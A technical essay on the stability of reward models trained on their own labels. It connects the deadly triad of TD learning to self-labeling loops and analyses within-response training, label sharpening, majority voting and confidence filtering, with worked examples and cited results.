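- function approximation, meaning that states share parameters
- bootstrapping, meaning that targets contain the model's own predictions
- off-policy data, meaning that states appear in the data in different proportions from those the evaluated policy would produce

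According to the lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation*, any two of shared parameters, bootstrapping and off-policy data are fine together, but all three may be unstable. Without shared parameters, the table proof applies. Without bootstrapping, the targets don't depend on the model and training is ordinary regression. Without off-policy data, the theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy applies, but only to linear models, and their spiral example shows that it doesn't extend to nonlinear ones. The loop can still converge with all three present, as it does in the two-state example when 97% of the data come from state 2 and 3% from state 1.

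### A stable loop can converge to a bad answer

Kolter shows that off-policy data can do damage even when the loop converges. Kolter's example again has two states, and from either state the agent is equally likely to stay or move to the other. The discount is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The model has one feature, with values 1 and 1.051, so w = 1 predicts both true values to within 0.001.

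The agent spends half its time in each state, and with data in that proportion the fixed point is w = 0.998. It moves away as state 1 supplies more of the data:

| Data from state 1 | Fixed point w | Predictions (true values 1 and 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 | 0.998 and 1.049 |
| 70% | 1.31 | 1.31 and 1.38 |
| 71% | 3.68 | 3.68 and 3.86 |
| 71.1% | 10.5 | 10.5 and 11.0 |

The loop is stable in all four rows. It becomes unstable at about 71.14%, and just below that share the error in the fixed point can be arbitrarily large. This happens because the fixed point is a ratio whose denominator measures how strongly the loop corrects deviations, and that denominator goes to zero at the edge of stability. The numerator, which contains the rewards, isn't quite zero there, so a tiny error in what the model can represent becomes a huge error in what it learns. Convergence also slows as the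 correction weakens. At 71.1%, a round of full refitting removes only about 0.002% of the remaining distance to the fixed point.

Kolter concludes that a good learning method needs more than convergence, and proposes reweighting the data so that averaging the model's predictions over next states and then projecting the result cannot expand distances, even without the discount. This condition is stricter than stability, and in this example it limits state 1 to about 51% of the data. For distributions that meet the condition, Kolter proves an error bound like the on-policy one, but with an additional factor for how far the data are from the stationary distribution.

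Later theory has mostly refined these results. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) cites results in which the ratio between an off-policy method's error and the best achievable error is arbitrarily large in the worst case, and derives bounds that depend on the particular problem instead. A ridge penalty can ensure that a fixed point exists, but *Target Networks and Over-parameterization* cites earlier work in which that fixed point is less accurate than setting every parameter to zero. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) extends a standard stability theorem to data that arrive as one correlated sequence, and covers off-policy methods that credit each reward to several earlier states. The extended theorem still requires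 the average update to be stable, so the 96% threshold in the two-state example remains.

### What happened in deep networks

In the 2010s, deep Q-networks (DQN) learned to play many Atari games while combining all three ingredients of the triad. A Q-network predicts the value of each possible action, and its target includes the highest value predicted for any next action. Van Hasselt and colleagues investigated why DQN did not diverge. They trained variants of DQN on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings, three runs each. The settings varied how the target was computed, how many steps of real reward it included, the size of the network, and how strongly training favoured examples with large errors.

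Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. The researchers called any prediction beyond that limit "soft divergence". No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs where the network itself supplied the targets. Predictions often rose above a million before they fell back below 100, much as in the two-state example with an extra parameter.

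The rate depended on each part of the triad:

- Bootstrapping: for ordinary Q-learning, 94% of runs soft-diverged when the target contained one step of real reward, and 21% when it contained ten.
- Data: favouring examples with large errors raised the rate from 52% to 77% for ordinary Q-learning, and from 2% to 23% for the most stable kind of target.
- Function approximation: the researchers expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. For ordinary Q-learning the opposite happened, with 53% for small networks and 67% for larger ones.

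The rate also depended on which network supplied the target's value. It fell to about 10% when a delayed copy of the network supplied the value of an action chosen by the current network, and was 33% when the delayed copy chose the action and the current network supplied its value. Part of the inflation is unrelated to the triad, because the highest of several noisy predictions tends to be too high.

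Runs with impossible values usually played worse. Some played reasonably well with values around 1,000, apparently because the actions were still ranked in roughly the right order. This is relevant to reward models because Bradley–Terry comparisons don't depend on absolute levels either.

These rates come from short runs of small convolutional networks in 2018, so they are weak evidence about the rates in a language model. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting as a weakness of reinforcement learning, and adds that the algorithms can converge to poor policies without any diagnostic sign.

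### What carries over to self-labeling

Each element of TD learning has a rough counterpart in a loop that trains a reward model on its own labels.

| TD learning | Self-labeling loop |
|---|---|
| Reward | Outside label |
| Discount | Reliance on the model's own predictions |
| Next state, where the model makes the target | Input at which the labeler predicts |
| Current state, where the model fits the target | Input in the training example |
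| Behaviour distribution, which determines how often each state appears | Pool being labeled, after any filtering |

The matches in the first two rows are inexact. In TD learning, every target includes a reward, even if it is zero, but an outside label affects only the examples that have one. A developer also sets the discount directly, while its counterpart, the reliance on self-labels, varies by direction. This reliance equals 1 − w, where w is the weight on outside labels, only if the labeled and self-labeled data vary equally in every direction and there is no penalty. It is 1 in a direction that the outside labels miss.

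The rows about inputs decide whether the loop can diverge. Let φ be the features of the input where the model fits a self-label and φ′ those of the input where the labeler made it, and let C be the mean of φφ′ᵀ. The derivation of the linear update goes through as before, except that C replaces B, the mean of φφᵀ, in the term that contains the old model. The gain matrix becomes

G = (wA + (1 − w)B + rI)⁻¹ (1 − w)C.

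If the two inputs are the same, C equals B and no gain exceeds 1. This kind of divergence can therefore happen only when a target is made at one input and fitted at another, because C can then be larger than B.

The same is true of nonlinear models, because a label that exactly copies the model's prediction for an input has zero error at that input before training starts. The examples of Baird and of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy are therefore not evidence that relabeling a fixed pool makes scores grow without limit. Random drift, hard labels and a changing policy are separate risks.

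A reasonable-looking choice can introduce a mismatch. Suppose a developer wants the reward model to score a summary as highly as the full answer it summarizes, and so labels the summary with the model's score for the full answer. The only feature is the number of cited sources, which is 2 in the full answer and 1 in the summary, and the model gives θ points per source. The full answer scores 2θ, and because the summary has only one source, fitting it to that label doubles θ every round. Adding an equal number of full answers labeled with their own scores lowers the gain from 2 to 1.2. This is the two-state example with a discount of 1.

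Outside labels can stabilize the loop, but a few may not be enough. If they cover the same mix of inputs and have weight w, the gain is 1.2 × (1 − w), which is below 1 only if w exceeds one sixth. At w = 0.1 the gain is 1.08, and a deviation grows about 47-fold in 50 rounds. If the targets were made at the inputs where they are fitted, any positive weight would be enough.

The on-policy theorem suggests a way to test such a design. In a stationary process, next states have the same distribution as current states, so the averaging step doesn't expand distances. The same argument works for self-labels if, in every direction, the features where the labeler predicts have a mean square no larger than the features where the model trains. No gain then exceeds 1 in magnitude. The developer can meet this condition by using each pair both ways, with the prediction on the full answer as the label for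 the summary and vice versa. This lowers the gain in the example to 0.8.

As in Kolter's example, a stable loop can still converge to the wrong answer. Without outside labels, the two-way loop drives θ to zero, because the only way to give both texts the same score is to ignore the sources. With outside labels at w = 0.1 and no penalty, θ converges to 36% of the value outside labels alone would give. If the self-labels were made at the same inputs where they are fitted, θ would still converge to the full outside-label value.

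The loop of He et al. passes this check because it labels a pair of responses and trains on the same pair. In Zuo et al., the majority-vote rewards are always 0 or 1, so the targets cannot grow. In Yuan et al., the model grades a response inside a grading prompt, then learns to produce it in reply to the original prompt. The inputs differ, but the grades are capped and only determine which response is preferred. Nikulkov's within-response training is the closest to TD learning because it trains scores at earlier points in the text to match later scores.

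For a loop with a mismatch, a developer can estimate B and C from the features of a sample of training examples and compute the eigenvalues of G. For a neural network, this calculation is exact only if training changes only the final linear layer. Otherwise the features also change, and the result describes the loop only at the start.

### Algorithms that avoid the divergence

Researchers in reinforcement learning often can't avoid the mismatch because the method depends on learning from the next state, so they have developed several ways to make it safe.

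Residual-gradient methods, which Baird proposed together with the counterexample, change what training minimizes. Ordinary TD learning treats the target as a constant, although it depends on the same parameters as the prediction. A residual-gradient method accounts for that dependence and moves the prediction and target towards each other. In the two-state example, the expected update becomes −(0.9604d₁ + 0.0004d₂) × w, which shrinks w whatever share of the data comes from each state. But if all the data come from state 2, w shrinks a hundred times more slowly than it does under TD learning. Random transitions also bias the method. As Kang explains, a target computed from one sampled next state is right on average, but the squared error is too large on average because it includes the target's variance. Correcting this takes two independent next states from the same starting point, and a real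 environment gives only one.

A self-labeling loop rarely has the sampling problem, because the labeler can score a known text without randomness. Its worse problem is that giving every text the same score would meet its objective perfectly. A residual-gradient method without outside labels therefore replaces a risk of divergence with a risk of collapse.

Gradient-TD methods keep a second set of parameters that estimates a correction to the update. They converge on off-policy data with linear models, and their computation per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They require tuning a second learning rate and storing twice as many parameters. They also converge to the fixed point of ordinary TD learning, so Kolter's objection applies to them in full.

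Emphatic TD learning changes the weight of each update instead. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, give more weight to states whose values are used in other states' targets, and prove that this makes the average update stable for linear models. With equal data from both states in the two-state example, the method puts 99.5% of the weight on state 2, well above the 96% that stability requires. It needs only one set of parameters, but the weights can vary enormously from step to step, which makes learning noisy. The total weight in this example is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at a discount of 0.99 and infinite without discounting.

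Van Hasselt and colleagues observed in 2018 that researchers had mostly not extended these methods to nonlinear models and that few practitioners used them. A developer who trains a reward model on self-labels can usually do something simpler, which is to have the labeler score the same input the model is trained on. An agent in an environment doesn't have that option.

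## Train a reward model on its own later scores within a response

Within-response training teaches the model to predict the score of a whole response from an early part of it, so the labeler can't score the same input the model trains on. This is literally a form of TD learning. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes text generation as an undiscounted reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the only reward comes with the token that ends the response.

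### Two losses and a blocked gradient

A reward model built on a language model computes its output at each token from that token and the earlier ones only, so one pass over a response gives a score for every partial response. Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains all of these scores with the two terms it adds to the Bradley–Terry loss. Let r(k) be the score after k tokens and n the length of the response. For each response, the terms are:

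- lookahead: 0.01 × the sum of (r(k) − stop(r(n)))² over all k below n
- smoothness: 0.1 × the sum of (r(k) − stop(r(k + 1)))² over all k below n

The function stop() blocks the gradient through the value inside it, so the loss moves the earlier score towards the later one but not the reverse. Lookahead has the form of Monte Carlo learning, and smoothness has the form of one-step TD learning with a discount of 1.

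Nikulkov proves two lemmas about the scores that these losses train a model to predict. In the first, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is f*, the average final score over all continuations of a partial response. Any other prediction f has a mean squared error larger by exactly (f* − f)². The second lemma covers scores computed backwards from the final score, with each set to the average of the next one. Because an average of averages is the overall average, every score again equals the expected final score.

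A small example shows why the second lemma needs the blocked gradient. Suppose all responses to a prompt have three tokens and begin with the same one. The second token is X or Y with equal probability. Responses with X get a final score of 4 or 2 equally often, and responses with Y always get 0. The correct scores are 3 after X, 0 after Y and 1.5 after the first token. If the smoothness gradient also flowed into the targets, each intermediate score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. With the final scores held fixed, the scores would be 2.25 after X and 0.75 after Y, so the gap between them would be 1.5 instead of 3.

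*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects to fitting every partial response to the reward of the one continuation in the data, because the correct value is the average reward over many possible continuations. The first lemma resolves this objection only for unlimited data. In practice, long partial responses almost never occur twice, so the network has to average over similar ones. The paper proposes matching only the aggregate of a response's predictions to its reward, which leaves the individual scores less constrained. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* criticizes another family of reward models for the same problem, because training that constrains only the total for a response barely determines the credit for each part.

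### The end of the response replaces the discount

A discount would do harm here because, at 0.99 per token, a final score 500 tokens away would count for only 0.7% of its value. But the convergence proof for tabular TD learning relied on the discount, so without one, something else has to keep training stable.

It arises because responses end and the last score has an outside label. Suppose the reward model in the three-token example is a lookup table of partial responses, with every entry starting at 10. Suppose also that the outside labels are ratings and that the data contain every continuation in the right proportion. Each round computes all targets from the previous round's table.

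| Round | After the first token | After X, after Y | Complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10, 10 | 4, 2, 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |

The first round corrects the scores of complete responses, because their targets are outside labels. The second round corrects the scores one token earlier, whose targets are now right, and the third corrects the rest. By the same backward induction, a table for responses of n tokens is exact after n rounds from any starting values. A single round is not a contraction, because the largest error is still 10 after the first one, but three rounds produce the same table from any starting values.

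*Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for sequences of varying length, using the chance that a sequence ends in place of a discount. If a sequence has at least probability ε of ending within m steps from any point, then m rounds shrink the largest difference to at most 1 − ε times its previous size.

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, use the same principle to avoid the deadly triad. They learn a separate value function for each number of remaining steps. Each function takes its targets from one with a shorter horizon, down to zero steps, where the value is known to be zero. On Baird's counterexample, their method converges to the correct values after some early instability. They note that the argument assumes separate weights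 for each horizon.

### Shared weights remove the guarantee

TCRM uses one set of weights for every position, so a correction at the last token also changes the earlier scores, and the other way round. Suppose a linear model gives θ points per token. Its three scores are θ, 2θ and 3θ. Let every complete response have an outside rating of 0, so that only θ = 0 is correct. The old model supplies the targets for the first two scores, and the outside label supplies the third. If the label has weight w relative to each self-label, a round of least squares multiplies θ by

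8 / (5 + 9w).

At w = 1 the gain is 0.57, so θ converges to zero. At w = 0.1 the gain is 1.36 and θ grows 21-fold in ten rounds, even though the responses are just as short and still end with correct labels. θ diverges whenever w is below one third. With equal weights, a linear model trained on whole responses never diverges, because it also trains at every position that supplies a target. The argument is much the same as for on-policy TD learning.

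Bradley–Terry labels can have a weaker effect on θ than ratings do. If both responses in a pair have three tokens, 3θ cancels out of the comparison, so the label has no effect on θ and the gain is 1.6. Only pairs of different lengths would counteract the growth. Without the blocked gradient, the smoothness loss would be 2θ² and pull θ to zero, so blocking the gradient makes training somewhat less stable but keeps the averages correct.

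This is a toy model, and Nikulkov reports no such growth in language models. De Asis and colleagues trained a network with shared hidden layers and a separate output for each horizon on a lunar-landing game. It learned steadily even without a discount, whereas a deep Q-network diverged immediately. But TCRM doesn't have a separate output for each distance from the end.

### Accuracy halfway through a response

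Nikulkov trained reward models of several sizes on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, holding out a tenth for testing. "Halfway" in the table means the model ranked two responses after seeing only the first half of each.

| Base model | Halfway, ordinary | Halfway, TCRM | Full response, ordinary | Full response, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
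| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The paper's headline result is an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but the model that reached 88.9% started from 60.1%. Accuracy on full responses changed by at most 0.6 points in all cases.

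The intermediate scores are only roughly the averages that the lemmas describe. If a score is a true average, the remaining error should be uncorrelated with it. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, which means that the intermediate scores are not extreme enough, and when one is high, the final score tends to be higher still.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. An 8-billion-parameter TCRM model, trained only on whether final answers were correct, reached an average F1 of 44.9 out of 100. The best comparable model without step labels reached 43.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on step labels reached 73.5. TCRM trained on the general preference pairs scored only 23.7. A falling score helps locate mistakes, but much less well than training on step labels.

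### Too much consistency flattens the scores

Nikulkov also varied the weight of the lookahead loss, with and without the blocked gradient, in a Llama model trained without the smoothness loss. The gap in the table is the mean squared difference between intermediate and final scores.

| Lookahead weight | Accuracy, blocked | Gap, blocked | Accuracy, not blocked | Gap, not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
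| 0 | 92.6% | 11.41 | 92.6% | 11.41 |
| 0.01 | 92.7% | 2.13 | 92.6% | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 88.3% | 1.74 | 90.8% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 72.8% | 0.23 | 83.8% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 79.7% | 0.48 | 83.6% | 0.01 |

At a weight of 1 with the gradient blocked, the gap shrinks by 98%, so scores barely change within a response. Accuracy on full responses falls from 92.6% to 72.8%. Two responses to one prompt start from the same text, so if neither score moves much, their final scores can't be far apart. The collapse is partial, since accuracy is still well above chance. Blocking the gradient doesn't prevent this, because the same weights compute the early and late scores.

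The paper's text says that accuracy falls faster when the gradient is not blocked, but in the reported results it falls faster with blocking at every weight from 0.03 up. The column labels are probably right, because an unblocked loss closes the gap from both sides and should leave a smaller gap, as it does here. The results are also noisy, with accuracy higher at a weight of 3 than at 1. At the weight of 0.01 that Nikulkov uses, blocking makes almost no difference, so the case for blocking rests on the second lemma rather than this experiment.

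The smoothness loss does less damage. When it was used alone, accuracy was 91.5% with a weight of 3 and 87.3% with a weight of 10. A developer who adopts either loss should raise its weight gradually and check accuracy on complete responses against outside labels. The gap is useless as a target because constant scores would close it.

### New policies write different continuations

An expected final score depends on which policy writes the rest of the response. In the three-token example, suppose training teaches the policy to always choose X. The correct score after the first token rises from 1.5 to 3, but a reward model trained on the old responses still gives 1.5. Its scores for complete responses don't become outdated in this way, because nothing remains to be written.

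This matters in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. PPO uses a value model to predict the final reward at each token, and reinforces tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. Developers often start the value model from a copy of the reward model. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces a failure to this practice. Ordinary reward models tend to give incomplete text low scores, so the earliest tokens appear to do better than predicted, and the policy learns to write shorter and shorter responses. To prevent this, the paper proposes training the value model on responses from a fixed policy before PPO begins.

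*VAPO* (2025) trains the value model on observed final rewards instead of its own later predictions. In long responses, the final reward has little weight in a bootstrapped target. With TD(λ) at λ = 0.95, it makes up 0.6% of the target for a token 100 tokens before the end.

TCRM already trains the intermediate scores, so Nikulkov used one frozen model as both reward model and value model in PPO. This cut peak memory from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes and the time per step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. A separate reward model gave the resulting policy scores similar to those of ordinary PPO. A second variant, which added a small trainable part to the value model, saved as much memory but no time. An AI judge preferred this variant's answers in 33.7% of cases and ordinary PPO's in 34.3%.

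These results suggest that the scores remain reliable when the policy changes moderately. They are weak evidence about larger changes, because the KL divergence from the starting policy was 26% lower with the frozen model than with ordinary PPO, and no response exceeded 1,024 tokens. For a loop that runs for many rounds, it is safer to collect new responses from the current policy and retrain the intermediate scores on them.

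### True labels at the end, or at every step

TCRM's lookahead target is the model's own final score, which outside labels influence only through comparisons. Maystre and colleagues train classifiers to predict a text's category as they process it. They instead fit the last prediction directly to an outside label, the text's true category. The target for each earlier prediction mixes later predictions with that label, as in TD(λ).

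They compared this with fitting every prediction directly to the true label. On medical abstracts with 23 categories, the new method raised accuracy from 30.5% to 33.7% after four tokens and from 81.1% to 81.8% on full texts. The direct method needed a model about ten times larger to match it there. On one of the four datasets, the direct method was slightly better on full texts. They also trained a model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, and after eight tokens it could tell correct from incorrect ones almost 70% of the time. Dropping unpromising solutions after ten tokens gave the same accuracy with 23% to 33% fewer tokens.

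Maystre and colleagues explain the advantage of bootstrapping with a lookup table. If sequences pass through layers of W states each and mix freely, bootstrapping reduces the squared error for first-layer states by a factor of W, because sequences that reach the same state share information. But two different partial texts can't become the same text later, so in a table of partial texts, bootstrapped and direct estimates would be identical. Any gain in a language model therefore has to come from weights shared between similar texts, and that sharing also removes the convergence guarantee.

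Nikulkov adapted this method to preference pairs and found it weaker than TCRM. Halfway through a response, it scored 71.7% for the Llama model, compared with 84.7% for TCRM.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, apply TD learning to whole reasoning steps. Their training data include labels for whether each step is correct, so outside information enters throughout the response. They also use a discount and clamp the targets to between 0 and 1, so the targets can't grow without bound. The resulting scores change more smoothly, with an average TD error of 0.174 instead of 0.281. When the reward model picked the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem in a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 58.4% on one base model and from 44.8% to 45.6% on another. With 128 solutions, accuracy rose on the first base model but fell on the second.

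It is unclear how much of this is due to bootstrapping. Under the published formula, a correct step earns a reward between 1 and 2, so its one-step target is clamped to 1 whatever the model predicts for the next step.

Smoother scores also didn't make the reward model safe to use as the only reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by reinforcement learning and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. Before this training, its accuracy was 38.4% with their prompt. Accuracy rose to 44.9% when the reward was a mechanical check of the final answer, and to 47.6% when the reward was 80% check and 20% TDRM score. It fell to 27.5% when the reward was the TDRM score alone.

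## Choose how predictions become labels

In the linear model, the self-labels were exact scores. Most published loops convert the prediction, for example into a bare verdict that response A is better, and then discard verdicts that look unreliable. Such conversions can raise the gain above 1 even on a fixed pool of pairs, where the labeler predicts on the same inputs the model trains on.

### How each kind of label changes the margin

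Take one pair of responses, A and B. The margin m is the score gap r(A) − r(B), and the Bradley–Terry model turns it into a preference σ(m), the predicted probability that A is better. A self-label q, between 0 and 1, is the target for that preference. Suppose for now that the model can fit every pair separately. Its loss on the pair is lowest when the new preference equals q, so the new margin is

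m′ = log(q / (1 − q)).

A soft label is the old model's predicted preference probability, q = σ(m). Training on it gives a new margin equal to the old one, so the gain is 1 and the model learns nothing.

A temperature T divides the margin before the conversion, so q = σ(m/T) and m′ = m/T. A temperature of 0.8 multiplies every margin by 1.25 each round, which compounds to 9.3 over ten rounds. A temperature above 1 shrinks the margins.

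A hard label sets q to 1 if the model scores A higher and to 0 if it scores B higher. No finite margin gives a preference of exactly 1, so without a penalty the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and training pushes the margin towards infinity. A penalty of 0.01 times the squared margin would stop it at about 2.8. Label smoothing replaces 1 with a smaller value, and a value of 0.9 would stop the margin at about 2.2. In both cases, the new margin depends only on the sign of the old one.

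The table follows a pair that starts with a margin of 0.5, which is a 62% preference for A.

| Label | New margin | Preference after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | m | 62% |
| Soft, temperature 1.25 | 0.8m | 51% |
| Soft, temperature 0.8 | 1.25m | 99% |
| Hard | grows without limit | approaches 100% |
| Hard, smoothed to 0.9 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Hard, but only for preferences of at least 80% | m (no label) | 62% |

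The threshold in the last row corresponds to a margin of 1.39. Pairs above it get a hard label, and the rest get none. In a real network, training on the confident pairs also changes the margins of the others, because the same weights score every pair, so more pairs may cross the threshold in later rounds.

Shared weights don't change the result for soft labels. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, points out that without a penalty, the old model already fits its own soft labels perfectly. Likewise, a linear model can match every label sharpened with temperature T by dividing its parameters by T, which raises its confidence but leaves its rankings unchanged. Hard labels, however, discard the sizes of the margins, so many parameter settings can match them, and those settings may rank new pairs differently.

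Sharpening can also outweigh a small share of outside labels. Suppose human annotators split evenly on a pair and outside labels have weight w. The new preference is then w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × σ(m/T), so each round multiplies a margin near zero by about (1 − w)/T. At a temperature of 0.8, small margins shrink only if w exceeds 20%. If w is 10%, a slight initial preference for one response grows to 88%, even though the annotators are evenly split.

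### Votes amplify whichever side is ahead

A language model that judges pairs by writing a verdict may give different verdicts on different runs, so developers often ask several times and take the majority. Suppose the labeler picks A with probability p and votes three times. A wins the vote if all three verdicts favour it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). If training makes the next model pick A as often as the vote did, the update map is

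p → p²(3 − 2p).

Its fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. The gain is 6p(1 − p), which is 1.5 at the middle fixed point and 0 at the ends. A pair that starts at 0.55 rises to 0.57, 0.61, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.83 over five rounds and passes 0.99 in the eighth. A pair that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.17 after five rounds and below 0.01 in the eighth. As in the loop that squares the odds, the starting point decides the outcome, regardless of which response is better.

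Votes with more verdicts do this faster. The gain at ½ is 1.875 with five verdicts and about 0.8√n with a larger odd number n. Training on the share of votes, so that two out of three becomes q = ⅔, brings the average gain back to 1.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to where such a loop ends, because the map acts on each pair separately. Suppose a labeler is right 90% of the time on six pairs out of ten and 30% of the time on the other four, for an average accuracy of 66%. The loop takes accuracy to 100% on the first six pairs and 0% on the other four, so the average falls to 60%. If the same votes served as rewards for a policy, the policy's answers would also change, which requires a separate analysis.

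### Sampled labels preserve proportions

Hard labels can exaggerate a tendency in the data even when the model has learned it correctly. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs that otherwise look alike. A calibrated model, whose stated probabilities match actual frequencies, gives the longer response a 60% chance of being preferred in each of these pairs. Hard labels then mark the longer response as the winner every time, so 60% becomes 100% in a single round. If 10% of the training data keep their outside labels, the longer response is still marked as the winner in 96% of these pairs.

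Drawing each label at random from the model's own prediction avoids this. The longer response gets the label with probability 0.6, so its share stays at 60% on average. But sampling adds noise. With 1,000 such pairs per round and no outside labels, the share typically moves by about 1.5 percentage points in the first round and is about 5 points from 60% after ten. The share follows a random walk, which ends at 0% or 100% given enough rounds.

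Real models are not perfectly calibrated. Suppose each trained model favours length by 1 percentage point more than its training data did. Without outside labels, the excess grows by 1 point every round. If outside labels make up a share w of the data, each round multiplies the existing excess by (1 − w) and adds 1 point, so the excess settles at 1/w points, or 10 points for w = 0.1. This limit holds only if the predicted labels are soft or sampled. Hard labels would push the share of labels favouring the longer response to 96% regardless of calibration.

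### Hard labels with a confidence threshold

He and colleagues (2024) combine hard labels with the 0.8 threshold in their semi-supervised reward modeling. They tested three models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. Chat Hard is one of its categories. Llama 3 8B started with human labels for one sixteenth of the data, and Gemma 2B started with labels for a quarter. PairRM was already a reward model, so it got no human labels during the loop.

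| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, Chat Hard | Gemma 2B, average | Gemma 2B, Chat Hard | PairRM, average | PairRM, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 53.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 53.3 |
| After human labels | 68.8 | 40.8 | 52.4 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 79.0 | 52.9 | 55.3 | 37.1 | 68.7 | 43.2 |
| Round 2 | 82.8 | 64.0 | 62.2 | 37.1 | 69.0 | 38.4 |
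| Round 3 | 84.2 | 59.2 | 62.5 | 35.7 | 70.1 | 43.0 |
| All labels human | 86.2 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 37.5 | – | – |

For Llama, three rounds of self-labeling closed most of the gap between training on a sixteenth of the labels and training on all of them. The gains shrank with each round, but three rounds are too few to tell where further rounds would lead.

Gemma's score on Chat Hard fell while the model was training on human labels only, before self-labeling began. Training on all the human labels gives almost the same low score. According to He and colleagues, the ordinary Chat category favours longer responses and Chat Hard favours simpler ones, and a small model can't do well on both. PairRM's result is more worrying because it lost ten points on Chat Hard during self-labeling, with no outside labels to correct it, as one would expect if its preference for longer responses had grown.

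PairRM's accuracy on the Safety category rose from 39.8% to 84.1% in the first round. If training on each pair's label had affected only that pair, a model that was wrong on most safety pairs would have become more confident in its wrong answers. So training on other pairs' labels must have corrected many of its answers on safety pairs. He and colleagues suggest that PairRM's original training data lacked safety examples and that the unlabeled pool made up for this.

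The calibration results also fit the analysis of temperature. Before self-labeling, Gemma was underconfident: it was right more often than its stated probabilities implied. After three rounds, its probabilities were closer to its actual accuracy. A gain above 1 helps an underconfident model at first but makes it overconfident if the rounds continue.

### Starting above 50% is not enough

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses a filter that changes as the model improves. A first reward model trains on 15% of the labels in a dataset, then gives each response in the remaining pairs a probability of being good. The loop keeps a pair if one response is above 0.55 and the other is below 0.45. When too few pairs meet this condition, it keeps pairs whose two probabilities differ by at least 0.3, and when too few meet that condition, it stops. The training loss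 is zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin, so these hard labels do not make margins grow without limit.

Across three models and four datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, Llama 3 8B rose from 56.9% to 68.6% using 15% of the labels, compared with 70.5% for training on all of them. With 60% of the labels, the loop reached 71.8%. The first round helped most. The second helped least and lowered accuracy for one model on one dataset, apparently because it added more easy pairs like those the model had already learned.

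The paper's assumptions don't establish its theorem that such a loop converges to a model at least as accurate as the first one. Huang and colleagues summarize the theorem's condition as a starting accuracy above 50%, but the formal version also assumes that the confident labels are right more than half the time in every round, which is much of what needs to be proved.

In a counterexample with 100 pairs, one response is much longer in 40 of them, and the model confidently picks it. It is right in 24 of those 40, or 60%. In the other 60 pairs, the lengths are similar, and the model judges by content, less confidently but correctly in 51. Its overall accuracy is 75%. The filter keeps only the 40 confident labels, which all favor the longer response. If the next model learns to always pick the longer response, and the longer response is better in 60% of all pairs, accuracy falls from 75% to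 60%, although both assumptions hold before and after the round.

The proof is wrong that training on mostly correct labels can't make the model worse. Labels that are 60% correct can easily harm a model that is 75% correct. A smaller gap is that even if accuracy never fell, and so had to converge, the models could keep changing, since very different models can be equally accurate. Huang and colleagues measured real gains, but the theorem doesn't explain them. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a rigorous analysis is still needed.

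### Labels with written reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on its own labels. The reward model labels each pair several times and takes the majority verdict. A separate model then writes a justification for that verdict, and the reward model trains on the verdict and the justification. The loop runs for three rounds with a new batch each time, and it keeps the 500,000 most confident of 750,000 examples. Because it keeps a fixed number of examples rather than all those above a confidence threshold, the amount of data stays the same even if confidence rises for no good reason.

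On RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models notice subtle differences, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7%. A model of the same size that trained only on the labeled data scored 79.2%. Several variants help to locate the source of the improvement:

- Self-training on verdicts without written reasons gave 80.4%.
- Using reasons that the reward model wrote itself gave 84.1%.
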